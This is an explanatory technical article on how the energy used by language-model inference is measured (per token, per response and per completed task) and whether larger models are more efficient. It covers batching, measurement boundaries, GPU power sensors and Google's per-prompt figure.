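# Energy per Task in Language Model Inference: How It Is Measured and Whether Larger Models Are More Efficient

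## What it takes to run a language model, and what the question about scale means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Running a finished model is called inference, as distinct from training, the long computation that produces the model. Every request uses electricity, and the amount depends on the model, the chips, the length of the answer and how many other people the server is answering at the same time. Developers publish many models in several sizes, so anyone paying for the electricity soon has to ask whether larger models are more efficient. A larger model does more arithmetic for each word, which should make it less efficient, but it also gets more of its work right, which should save energy on failures and second attempts. People who disagree about which effect is larger are often measuring different things.

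### Power and energy

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which energy is used, so energy is power multiplied by time. IEEE gives the example of a 2-kilowatt heater that runs for three hours and uses 6 kilowatt-hours. One watt for one second is a joule (J), and one watt for one hour is a watt-hour (Wh), so 1 Wh = 3,600 J and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. Researchers tend to give joules for a single word and watt-hours for a whole answer, and it is easy to make a mistake when converting between them.

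Dividing a chip's power by its speed gives the energy used per unit of output. A chip that draws 600 watts while generating 1,200 words a second uses 0.5 J per word. A 300-watt chip that takes three times as long to generate the same text uses 0.75 J per word, so lower power doesn't necessarily mean lower energy use.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a tenant pastes part of a lease into a chat assistant and asks how much notice to give. The software first splits this prompt into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each often a word or part of one. Each family of models has its own list of possible tokens, so another family may split the same lease into more or fewer tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the example used here, have a list of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Suppose the prompt is 1,000 tokens long and the answer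 is 300.

The tokens pass through a stack of layers, where the chip combines them with the model's parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. Qwen3-32B has 32 billion parameters in 64 layers. The parameters take up about 64 gigabytes of memory in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits (two bytes) for each number, and half that in FP8, an 8-bit format. The chip, usually a GPU (a processor that does many calculations at once), keeps the parameters in fast memory beside its arithmetic units.

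After its main training, a model only continues text, so it might follow the tenant's question with three more questions. Developers therefore train it further to follow requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat assistants. Alibaba put its larger Qwen3 models through four stages of this further training and trained the smaller ones partly on the output of larger ones. The finished models have a thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before answering. In this mode, a model might generate 2,000 tokens of reasoning before the 300-token answer about the lease. The server uses energy to generate all of these tokens, even if the tenant never sees the reasoning.

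The work then has two phases, prefill and decode, which *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes from the standpoint of chip designers at Google. In prefill, the chip reads the prompt, processing all 1,000 tokens in parallel. Each parameter it fetches from memory is therefore used for 1,000 tokens, and the speed of the chip's arithmetic usually limits how fast this phase runs. In decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. It goes through the whole model about 300 times, once for each token.

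Serving a single user makes very poor use of the hardware. Every decode step fetches 64 gigabytes of parameters, uses each of them once and produces one token. Over the whole answer, the chip moves about 19 terabytes to write a couple of paragraphs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data from memory. The chip draws power the whole time.

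During decode, the chip also stores intermediate results, known as keys and values, for each token already read or written, so that it doesn't have to compute them again at every step. This store is called the KV cache, and it grows with the length of the text. For each token, Qwen3-32B keeps 8 sets of keys and 8 of values in each of its 64 layers, and each set holds 128 numbers of two bytes. That makes 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or about a quarter of a megabyte per token. By the end of the answer about the lease, the cache for its 1,300 tokens takes up 0.34 gigabytes. A conversation of 32,000 tokens needs 8.4 gigabytes, and eight such conversations need more memory than the model's parameters do.

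Operators make decode more efficient by batching. The server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests is called the batch size. Each time the server fetches the parameters, it generates one token for every request in the batch. For example, on a chip with 96 gigabytes of memory, the parameters leave 32 gigabytes free, enough for the caches of about 90 requests like the tenant's. A decode step then moves about 95 gigabytes and yields 90 tokens, so each token requires roughly one gigabyte of memory traffic instead of 64. Energy per token also falls a long way, but not by the same factor, because a busy chip draws more power and each step takes longer. *InfiniLoRA* (2026), a paper on serving software, reports that decode needs tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to use a GPU's memory fully, while prefill can keep a GPU busy with one.

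The same arithmetic limits batch size in two ways. That chip has room for only three conversations of 32,000 tokens, so long texts force small batches, in which each token accounts for a larger share of the energy. Larger batches also make each step take longer, which raises the inter-token latency, the time between one output token and the next, and users notice if a batch grows too large. An operator who always has a backlog of requests can keep the batch as full as these limits allow. This is called saturated serving, and most of the lowest energy figures come from it.

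When prefill and decode share a chip, a long prefill can delay the decode steps of every other request in the batch. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) gives this as a reason to run the two phases on separate hardware. An energy measurement of such a service has to include both sets of machines.

### What "larger" refers to

Qwen3-32B is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Each layer has a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion total parameters and 128 experts in each layer. The router selects 8 experts per layer, so the model uses about 22 billion parameters for each token, called its active parameters.

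Qwen3-235B-A22B has seven times as many total parameters as Qwen3-32B but only about two-thirds as many active ones. Neither number alone determines the resources needed to run it. All 235 billion parameters must be held in memory, which takes about 470 gigabytes in BF16 and therefore several GPUs. Using only some of the experts for each token saves arithmetic at any batch size, but the saving in memory traffic shrinks as the batch grows, because the router sends different tokens to different experts. If the router chose at random, a batch of 32 tokens would use about 87% of the experts in a layer, and the GPUs would have to read nearly all of the layer's weights. A claim about "larger models" therefore needs to specify whether it means total or active parameters.

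### Where the optimistic claim came from

The idea that a very large model might take little energy to run goes back at least to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3. That model had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier dense language model. The paper acknowledges that training took a great deal of computation, but argues that this should be spread over everything the model does afterwards. It says such models "can be surprisingly efficient once trained" and estimates that generating 100 pages of text takes around 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a few cents' worth of electricity.

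That is 4 Wh, or 14,400 J, per page. If a page holds about 650 tokens, each token takes about 22 J. This conversion is rough because the passage doesn't give the page length, the hardware, the batch size or how the number was derived. A year later, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, which is as much energy as generating about 320 million pages at 4 Wh each. It also described a possible saving from scale that the energy per page doesn't capture. A model like GPT-3 can take on a new task from a few examples, while smaller models of the time needed retraining for each one.

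The figure of 0.4 kilowatt-hours is out of date. It describes a model without instruction tuning, running on the hardware and software of 2020, and should not be used as an estimate for any current system. It also doesn't show that large models use less energy than small ones, because the passage compares the energy of running GPT-3 only with the energy of training it and gives no figure for running a smaller model. The passage also recommends distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a large one, to reduce the energy further. Its suggestion that a model's energy use should be judged by the amount of work the model does still holds.

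### Three readings of the claim

"Larger models are more energy-efficient" can mean that they use less energy per token, less per response of equal quality, or less per completed task. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

Energy per token is the energy used divided by the number of output tokens. It is the easiest of the three measures to take and the closest to the hardware. It tends to count against the claim that larger models are more efficient, because more active parameters mean more arithmetic for each token. But users want answers rather than tokens. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mainly reports energy per response, the energy used for one answer, right or wrong, because models can answer the same prompt at quite different lengths. A model that uses less energy per token can therefore use more per response if its answers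 are long enough.

Energy per response does not measure whether the answer was good, so the comparison has to be made at equal quality. This requires scoring the answers, then either comparing only models with similar scores or dividing the energy used for all answers by the number of correct ones to get energy per correct answer. With either method, the result applies only to the questions in the test, because two models may do equally well on simple requests and very differently on hard ones.

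Energy per completed task goes further by dividing the total energy used, including energy spent on failed attempts, by the number of tasks completed. It suits agents, systems in which a model works through a job in many steps and calls tools such as a database or a test program. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, describe how agents can waste energy. An extra turn means another pass over a longer text, a malformed tool call wastes a turn, and a wrong submission wastes the whole attempt. They compared number formats rather than model sizes, but the calculation is the same for both. Energy per completed task equals energy per token multiplied by the tokens used per completed task, plus the energy the machine uses between calls to the model. They also cite the AI company Anthropic, which in September 2026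 advised developers of coding agents to measure the financial cost of a task rather than the price per token.

Whether a larger model is more efficient can depend on whether energy is measured per token, per response or per completed task. In an invented example where the hardware stays the same throughout, a small model uses 0.2 J per token and writes 1,000 tokens per attempt, while a large one uses 0.6 J per token and writes 600. The large model uses three times as much energy per token, and it also uses more per response, 360 J against 200 J. If both models get easy questions right at these lengths, the small one is the better choice for those questions. On harder tasks, the small model succeeds in one attempt out of four and the large one in nine out of ten, so each completed task takes an average of 800 J with the small model and 400 J with the large one. If the large model succeeded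 in only four attempts out of ten, it would average 900 J per completed task, more than the small model.

### Two studies that measured many models

Much of the evidence on scale comes from two large sets of measurements from 2026. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu et al., 2026) is from the University of Michigan group behind the ML.ENERGY Benchmark, and *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) is from Oxford. Both teams measured the energy use of real chips under heavy load and ran the models with vLLM, a widely used serving program.

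| | Chung and colleagues, January 2026 | Yang and Armour, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 46, including image and video generators | 86 open-weight checkpoints from 11 families, half dense and half mixture-of-experts |
| Work given to the models | 7 tasks, of which 3 are text only | 7 scored benchmarks |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 and B200 GPUs | 6 platforms, from one consumer GPU to a server with eight H100s |
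| Configurations | 1,858 | 134 |
| Energy counted | GPUs | GPUs or equivalent accelerators |
| Answers checked | No | Yes |

The Michigan team wanted to know why energy use differs between setups. Its three text tasks are graduate-level science problems, general conversation and code completion. The researchers varied the batch size and the number of GPUs for each model, producing 1,858 configurations from 46 models. They sent in a set of requests, waited until the batch was full, and divided the energy used during that steady period by the number of tokens generated in it. Multiplying the result by the average answer length gives the energy per response. When comparing models, they generally use the setting at which each model uses the least energy, so the figures show each model's best case rather than what a typical operator would see.

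Yang and Armour asked how much energy it takes to reach a given level of ability. They tested open-weight checkpoints, which are published sets of model parameters that anyone can download. The checkpoints date from July 2024 to August 2026 and have from 0.8 billion to 400 billion parameters. The study compares serving configurations, each of which is a model together with its reasoning mode, number format and serving settings, so a model with a thinking mode appears at least twice. The benchmarks cover following instructions, general knowledge, science, two levels of mathematics, coding and tool use, and one pass through them takes just under 5,000 attempts. Each benchmark has an output cap, which limits how many tokens a model may write. The caps range from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and an answer cut off before it reaches a result counts as wrong.

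To keep the chips saturated, Yang and Armour sent each server 1.5 times its limit on simultaneous requests. They discarded the first 10% and the last 15% of each run, when the batch is filling or emptying. They then looked for the Pareto frontier, the configurations that no other beats on both score and energy. They did not combine score and energy into a single ratio because a model that uses very little energy can get a good ratio even if it is not very useful.

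Each study's design determines which interpretation of the question about scale it can address. Chung and colleagues can compare models' energy use per token and per response, but they did not score the answers, so their figures cannot show whether the answers were equally good. Yang and Armour can compare energy with score and calculate energy per correct answer. Neither team followed an agent through a long task, such as fixing a bug in a codebase, until a check confirmed the result. Evidence on energy per completed task therefore has to come from smaller studies, such as that of Abkin and colleagues, who ran two models on 29 such tasks. Yang and Armour also warn that their values describe busy servers and may not hold under lighter loads, such as when a company runs a model for a few employees.

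## Deciding which equipment to count, and reading the meter

Both of the large studies just described count only the GPUs' energy. That may be enough for ranking models on one machine, but whoever runs the machine also pays to power its fans, cooling and other processors. Anyone measuring a model's energy use, or judging someone else's figure, should therefore start with the measurement boundary, which is the equipment and periods that the figure covers.

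### From the chip to the building

The narrowest boundary in common use is the GPU board, which holds the chip and its fast memory. The next boundary adds the host, the ordinary processor (CPU) and memory that run the serving software and pass work to the GPU. The server also has fans, drives and a power supply, which loses some energy as heat.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured how much the equipment other than the GPUs adds on a server with two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and two large Intel processors. While an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B worked through 50 programming tasks, one at a time, the server drew 1,406 watts on average. The GPUs took 785 watts, the processors 333 and the main memory 14. The other 274 watts went to fans, conversion losses and smaller parts. Reading only the GPU sensors would have missed 44% of the energy. Across the three kinds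 of work tested (programming, mathematics problems and ordinary chat serving), the missing share was 41–45%.

The gap seems to come mostly from the machine, whose processors draw an unusual amount of power for a server with two GPUs, rather than from the agent. The GPUs' power did fall from about 800 watts to 150 while they waited for the processors to run the agent's commands and tests. But the share was almost the same for chat serving, and the processors drew about 340 watts whether the server received one request a second or sixteen. The team had no external meter to check the server's own total, and partly estimated how the 274 watts divide up.

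A boundary also defines the period over which energy is counted. Abkin and colleagues counted the processors and the GPU board over the whole of each task, including the time spent waiting between calls to the model. They left out the energy of loading the model into memory, because a server loads a model once and uses it for many tasks. Someone who starts a local model to ask a single question would need to include that energy.

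An operator also keeps spare machines running so that the service survives a failure or a sudden rush of users, and these machines use electricity while idle. The building uses more for cooling and for converting the incoming power. The building's overhead is usually expressed as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.1, the building uses another 0.1 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers.

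### Google's method and the 0.24 Wh prompt

Outsiders can't measure a company's idle machines, so the best evidence on the full boundary comes from an operator. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google measured the energy used by text prompts to its Gemini assistant. Google first identified every language model that serves the assistant, including the supporting models that classify and route prompts. It then found which machines ran each model and recorded the power those machines drew from their power supplies.

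For each machine and each hour, the method needs the average power of the host and of the accelerators (the GPUs or Google's own equivalent, TPUs). Their sum is P_total. It also needs the time for which the machine was assigned to the model, t_total, the part of that time it spent idle, t_idle, and its power when idle, P_idle. Summing over machines and hours gives:

- E_total = Σ P_total × t_total × PUE
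- E_overhead = Σ P_total × t_total × (PUE − 1)
- E_idle = Σ P_idle × t_idle
- E_active = E_total − E_overhead − E_idle
- E_host = E_active × P_host / P_total
- E_accelerators = E_active × P_accelerators / P_total

Dividing any of these energy totals by the number of prompts over the same period, a day or longer, gives the energy per prompt, or equivalently per response.

A hypothetical machine runs for one hour at an average of 2,000 watts, with 1,400 going to the accelerators and 600 to the host. For 12 minutes of that hour it is idle and draws 800 watts. With a PUE of 1.1, the total is 2,200 Wh, of which 200 is overhead and 160 is idle energy. The remaining 1,840 Wh is active energy, which splits in the same proportions into 1,288 for the accelerators and 552 for the host. Someone who counted only the accelerators' active energy would have to multiply it by 1.71 to get the total.

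Google leaves out the user's device and the network that carries a prompt to its data centres, because it doesn't control their energy use. It also leaves out training and data storage. It estimates that the network inside its data centres uses negligible energy for a text prompt.

The median prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, or 864 J, which Google says is one thirty-third of the figure a year earlier. When Elsworth and colleagues counted less equipment, to imitate earlier benchmarks, the figure was 0.10 Wh.

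| | Full method (average of all sites) | Share of 0.24 Wh | Narrow method (most efficient tenth of sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 58% | 0.10 Wh |
| Host processor and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% | 0.04 Wh, left out |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% | 0.02 Wh, left out |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | 8% | 0.01 Wh, left out |
| Published figure | 0.24 Wh | | 0.10 Wh |

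The boundary explains only part of the 2.4-fold difference between the two totals. The narrow method counts only the active accelerators, but it also takes its data only from the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, where the chips are presumably busiest. With all sites included, narrowing the boundary reduces the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, a factor of about 1.7. Restricting the sites reduces it further, to 0.10 Wh. In Google's announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) call the 0.10 Wh figure "an optimistic scenario at best".

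### What the median leaves out

Most of the criticism concerns Google's choice to report a median. Google uses a median because a few prompts, with very long texts or on rarely used models, take so much energy that they would dominate a mean. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, accepts this as a practical choice but also asks for percentiles and figures per token. The Decoder, a technology news site, objects that Google gives no average prompt length and leaves out heavier work such as analysing documents and generating images. Google also doesn't name the model behind the figure.

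The missing model name matters because of how Google calculates the figure. Google works out the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models from lowest to highest, and publishes the average for the model that serves the median prompt. Suppose one model serves 55% of prompts at 0.2 Wh each and another serves 45% at 1 Wh. The method gives 0.2 Wh, although the mean is 0.56 Wh. If a tenth of all prompts moved to the second model, the result would rise to 1 Wh without either model changing.

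Google concedes part of this. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, told Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data*, that summarising dozens of books would probably take more energy than the median prompt. The announcement's footnotes state that the figure doesn't represent every prompt and that no independent party has verified it. Savannah Goodman of Google explained the narrow scope in Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts*, saying that people had asked most about text and that there was little agreement on how to measure even that. ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI* quotes a Google statement defending the method as clear and repeatable, but the statement answered a dispute about water use and doesn't give the prompt lengths.

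These objections do little to weaken the breakdown into components, which is the most useful part for anyone else taking measurements. But they do rule out using the 0.24 Wh figure to compare model sizes. It comes without a model name, token count or scored answers, so nobody can convert it to energy per token or per correct answer. Sasha Luccioni, who works on standard energy ratings for AI models, welcomed the release but told Crownhart that it doesn't replace standardised comparisons.

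### Reading the meter

Nearly all published GPU figures come from a sensor on the board. The current passes through a small resistor, and a monitoring chip works out the power from the voltage across it. Nvidia's driver provides the readings through the NVML software library and the nvidia-smi command-line tool. Using the sensor costs nothing and needs no extra wiring, so researchers have tended to trust it.

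Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, checked how accurately GPUs report their own power use. They tested more than 70 GPUs with a program that switches the GPU between high and low power in a regular pattern. On the cards they could physically reach, they also put an external meter between the power supply and the GPU and read it 5,000 times a second.

The readings were wrong in scale and in timing. Nvidia specifies accuracy within 5 watts, but the team found errors of roughly 5% of the reading, or 35 watts on a GPU drawing 700. On each card the error was almost perfectly proportional to the power drawn, so comparing two language models on the same card is still sound. But the error differs between cards, even those of the same GPU model. If one card reads 5% high and another 5% low, their energy use will seem to differ by about 10% when it is the same.

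The timing errors can be much larger. On the A100 and H100, two common data-centre GPUs, the sensor updates every 100 milliseconds but measures only the last 25, so it misses three quarters of the running time. On several other recent GPUs, the default reading is an average over the past second, so the reading for a program that finishes in half a second includes whatever ran before it. Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary computing programs once each and used the readings without correction. The measured energy was wrong by 39% on average and by as much as 70%.

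They reduced this to about 5%, which is the error of the resistor itself. Their procedure is to repeat the program 32 times or for at least five seconds. On GPUs with gaps in their sampling, they add short pauses so that the sensor catches different parts of the work. The user then runs four separate trials and discards the period in which the reading is still rising. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an open-source external meter, points out that extending a test like this takes time and energy, and that the extended run may not behave like the real one.

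None of the nine programs was a chat model, so the 39% shouldn't be applied to the studies in this field. A saturated server runs for many minutes at nearly constant power, so the quarter of the time that the sensor covers is a fair sample of the rest, and the error should be close to the resistor's 5%. The error is much closer to the worst case when someone measures a single short answer from an idle GPU.

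Many GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they have used. Subtracting the total at the start from the total at the end gives the energy used in between, even if nobody reads the counter during that time. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) used these counters to track 208 H100s for four weeks, with one reading a minute. If the underlying sensor reads 5% high, the total will also be 5% too high. Intel processors have similar counters, known as RAPL, for the processor and its memory. Luo and colleagues found that the processor counters agreed with the server's separate management sensors to within 0.6%.

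Energy use is harder to measure on other machines. Nvidia's GB10, used in small desktop computers such as the DGX Spark, combines a processor and a GPU in one package. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a GB10 machine had no energy counter for the processor, which made it impossible to assign energy to individual programs. Yang and Armour nevertheless recorded processor and package energy on a GB10, and *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) describes reading the package total from the firmware. These reports differ most likely because the teams used different software interfaces. On the GH200, a larger combined chip, Yang and colleagues found that a reading labelled as the GPU's instantaneous power also included the processor's power.

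Programs such as Zeus and CodeCarbon save researchers from writing this code themselves, but they have no sensors of their own, so their figures include any errors in the hardware's readings. Saying that energy was measured with CodeCarbon also doesn't specify which equipment was counted, because the program can produce figures with different boundaries. According to Elsworth and colleagues, a study of the language model BLOOM used it to count GPU, processor and memory energy, while the AI Energy Score, a public rating scheme, uses it mainly for GPU energy.

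An external meter is the only reliable way to check the built-in ones. A meter at the wall plug measures the whole computer, including losses in its power supply, but can't separate the GPU from the rest. A meter on the GPU's own power cables can isolate the GPU, though the one Yang and colleagues used missed up to 10 watts that reach the GPU by another route.

The last decision is when to start and stop measuring. Near the end of a test, a few long answers can keep the GPU running while it produces very little output. Yang and Armour used the server's own token counts to find the period in which it was generating text, which excludes the start-up of the test program and the scoring of answers. They then trimmed both ends of that period as described earlier. The tokens and the energy have to be counted over the same period. Suppose a server draws 600 watts for 600 seconds and generates 600,000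 tokens, 480,000 of them in the steady middle 450 seconds. It uses 0.60 J per token over the whole run and 0.56 J over the steady part. Dividing the steady part's energy by all the tokens would give 0.45 J, which is too low. Trimming suits a service that is always busy. For a job that runs once and stops, the measurement should cover the whole run, because the job also uses energy during the slow ending.

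### How the boundary can reverse a comparison

Yang and Armour ran the same models and benchmarks on a GB10 and an RTX PRO 6000, a large graphics card. For the same work, the GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy as the RTX PRO 6000 if we count only the GPU, and 1.03 times as much if we count the GB10's whole package.

Comparing only the GPU readings is unfair because they cover different parts. The graphics card's reading includes its memory, but the GB10's excludes it because the memory is shared with the processor and has a separate power supply. Of the GB10 package's energy, 59% goes to the GPU, 10% to the processor cores and 31% to everything else, including the memory. Decode depends heavily on memory traffic, so leaving out the memory's energy makes the GB10 look considerably more efficient than it is.

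The wide comparison isn't quite fair either, since it counts the GB10's processor but not the processor of the computer that holds the graphics card. Subtracting the 10% used by the processor cores lowers the GB10's ratio from 1.03 to about 0.93. That is an upper limit for its GPU and memory alone, because some of the remaining 31% belongs to other circuits. The two machines are probably closer than 0.61 suggests, and only a meter at the wall would settle which uses less. The choice matters less for the GH200, which used 0.64 times the energy of the graphics card when the team counted its GPU and fast memory, and 0.73 times when they counted the whole module. *Energy per Successful Goal* avoids the problem by comparing joules only within one machine.

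Even that is not a complete safeguard when the boundary is narrow. The parts around the GPU draw fairly constant power, about 34 watts on the GB10 and several hundred on Luo and colleagues' server, so a wider boundary adds energy in proportion to running time. Suppose one model draws 400 watts at the GPU and writes 1,000 tokens a second, or 0.40 J per token, while another on the same server draws 700 watts and writes 1,600, or 0.44 J per token. If the rest of the server draws 600 watts, including it brings the first model to 1.00 J per token and the second to 0.81 J, which reverses their order. Models that run the GPU at similar power rank the same under either boundary, and Yang and Armour found that the GPU's share on the combined chips varied little between benchmarks or reasoning modes. The order is most likely to change when one model is much slower than the other or leaves the GPU half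 idle.

### From joules at the chip to watt-hours at the building

Suppose a GPU uses 1,000 J, or 0.28 Wh, to write an answer. Elsworth and colleagues' data imply that the whole facility uses 1.72 times as much energy as the active accelerators, so the answer would take about 0.48 Wh. As a rule of thumb, the AI Energy Score suggests adding 30% for the host and then applying a PUE of 1.2, for a combined factor of 1.56 and a total of 0.43 Wh. *MIT Technology Review* doubled the GPU figure, which would give 0.56 Wh here.

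Google's factor comes from its own machines in one month, and each part of it can differ elsewhere. Its hosts used 0.06 Wh for every 0.14 Wh at the accelerators, so the active server used 1.4 times the accelerators' energy. On Luo and colleagues' server the ratio was 1.7 to 1.8, before counting cooling or spare machines. The instruments may explain some of that difference, because Google reads its accelerators at the power supply, which probably includes losses that a sensor on a GPU board doesn't measure. Google's average PUE is also only 1.09. For the same 1,000 J at the accelerators, a server like Luo's in a building with a PUE of 1.5 would bring the total to about 0.73 Wh, even with no idle machines. Applying the full factor to a reading of the whole server would count the host twice.

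The factor of 1.7 also corrects only for missing equipment, not for how busy the chips were. In Google's data, the accelerators alone used 0.10 Wh per prompt at the most efficient sites and 0.14 Wh on average. A benchmark on a saturated server resembles the most efficient sites, so multiplying its result by 1.7 still assumes that the chips are always that busy.

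## Setting the serving conditions: batch size, latency, chips and number format

The number of requests a GPU handles at once can change the energy per token by a factor of more than 20, even with the same model and chip. By comparison, widening the measurement boundary from the GPU to the whole data centre raises the figure by a factor of about 1.7. A comparison of two models therefore needs fixed serving conditions, or the result may reflect the servers more than the models. Figures in this section are energy per token at the GPU unless the text gives another unit.

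### Why a full batch uses less energy per token

Each decode step reads the parameters once for the whole batch, so the requests share its energy:

energy per token = power × step time ÷ batch size

In this table, whose numbers are invented but realistic for a large data-centre GPU, power and step time rise much more slowly than the batch size:

| Batch size | Step time | Power | Energy per step | Energy per token | Static part |
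|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 300 W | 6.0 J | 6.0 J | 2.4 J |
| 32 | 25 ms | 450 W | 11.3 J | 0.35 J | 0.09 J |
| 256 | 60 ms | 650 W | 39 J | 0.15 J | 0.03 J |

The last column is the part due to static power, which a chip draws whether or not it is computing. The table assumes 120 watts, which *Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026) gives as the typical idle power of an H100. Static power accounts for 40% of the energy per token at batch size 1 and less than 20% at batch size 256.

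A lightly loaded chip draws less power, which can make it look more efficient than it is. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, ran models of about 4 billion parameters on an H200, a GPU rated at 700 watts. With one request at a time, the GPU drew only 150–215 watts, but it was running a computation less than half the time and spent much of that time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory.

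Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, estimated how much energy goes to keeping the chip ready. They loaded a model onto an H100 or H200, measured the chip's idle power, and multiplied it by the duration of each test. This idle energy made up a median of 52% of the energy used. The share was 79% for a single request with a short prompt and ten output tokens, and 31% for a batch of 16 with long prompts and 512 output tokens each. They used a basic research library rather than a production server, so the shares are probably lower in a well-tuned service.

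When traffic is light, idle power can account for most of the energy per response. An H100 idling at 120 watts uses 2,880 Wh a day. Spread over 1,000 requests a day, that is 2.9 Wh per response, twelve times the 0.24 Wh that Google reports for its median prompt. Over 100,000 requests, it is 0.03 Wh.

In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) found that the size of the loaded model makes no measurable difference to a GPU's idle power. The evidence was 18 days of records on 14 H100s and experiments on four kinds of GPU. Idle power rises by 26–67 watts per GPU when a program opens a session on the chip, because the session keeps the clock at full speed. A driver setting removes nearly all this increase. A large model still takes more energy to keep ready if it occupies more GPUs.

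### How much batching saves, and what limits it

Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5. Energy per token falls steeply at first, then levels off as the GPU approaches full use. For a Qwen3 coding model with 3 billion active parameters on one B200, it levelled off at a batch size of about 512. For DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, it was still falling at the largest batch that fitted in the memory of eight B200s.

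Yang and Armour tested the opposite extreme, one request at a time, which is also how the AI Energy Score tests models. They replayed requests from their competition mathematics and coding benchmarks to seven configurations on the server with eight H100s. On average, energy per token was 6.6 times as high as under saturated serving, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5 times. Throughput fell by a factor of 11, while power fell by a factor of only 1.5. A dense 70-billion-parameter model used 33 J per token, with the server's GPUs drawing 3.2 kilowatts to serve one user. The increase could well be different on a single GPU, since all seven configurations ran on the eight-GPU server.

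Ma and colleagues cut energy use by a factor of more than 20 by raising the batch size from 1 to 32. The three results are compatible because they cover different ranges of batch size. Chung and colleagues appear to start from batches of about 8, after much of the saving has already occurred. The models in the H200 test were small and wrote only about 1,000 tokens per answer, so the KV caches added little to each step. No single factor converts a figure for a lightly loaded server into one for a saturated server.

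Real requests don't arrive in batches, so energy per response also depends on how well the software groups them. Delavande and colleagues sent chat prompts to Llama 3.1 8B on an H100. Handling the requests one at a time in a standard research library used 0.12 Wh per response. A production server, which adds new requests to a running batch, used 0.0096 Wh, or 12.5 times less, though some of the gain came from faster code. With the same server software and four H100s, Llama 3.1 70B used as little as 0.024 Wh per response, a fifth of what the 8B model used when requests were handled one at a time.

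The same paper reports a hundredfold saving from sending requests at regular half-second intervals, which reduces the energy per request to 0.0011 Wh, or 4 J. This can't be all the energy the GPU used, because two requests a second at 4 J each come to 8 watts, and an idle H100 draws about 120 watts. The figure probably leaves out the energy the GPU uses between requests.

The memory taken up by KV caches limits batch size, and this can affect energy use more than the number of parameters does. In the ML.ENERGY Benchmark, Chung and colleagues compared Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Phi-3 Small (7 billion) on an A100. Because of how its attention layers are designed, Mini's cache is three times as large as Small's. Small could therefore run in larger batches, and it used less energy per response than Mini.

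Long prompts also reduce the energy saved by batching. For Llama 3.2 1B with ten-token answers, Vellaisamy and colleagues found that raising the batch size from 1 to 16 cut energy per token by a factor of 6.3 with 512-token prompts, but by a factor of only 1.17 with 4,096-token prompts. With the longer prompts, most of the work is prefill, which gains little from batching.

Operators can also set the maximum batch size too high. If the caches no longer fit, the server has to remove some requests and resume them later, either by recomputing their caches or by copying the caches to the host's memory and back. Both methods use energy without producing tokens. When Chung and colleagues overloaded a server running Mistral Nemo this way, energy per response generally rose with the overload, and copying used less energy than recomputing.

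### Comparing models at the same latency

Users notice two kinds of delay. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the start of the answer, and is mostly queueing and prefill. Inter-token latency is roughly the duration of a decode step. In the invented table above, it rises from 20 milliseconds at batch size 1 to 60 milliseconds at batch size 256.

The acceptable delay depends on the use. For a chatbot, the ML.ENERGY Benchmark suggests an average of 100 milliseconds per token, which is about 7.5 words a second and fast enough for most readers. Chung and colleagues found that the best setting for Llama 3.1 8B within this limit averaged 77 milliseconds per token and used 44% less energy per response than the fastest setting. Code is often useful only once it is complete, so for coding the limit should apply to the time for the whole answer.

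A time–energy curve lets readers compare configurations at the same latency. Each point on the curve is one batch size, with inter-token latency on the horizontal axis and energy per token on the vertical axis. The most efficient option within a latency limit is the lowest point at or to the left of that limit. The right-hand end of the curve gives the lowest energy per token the configuration can reach if latency doesn't matter.

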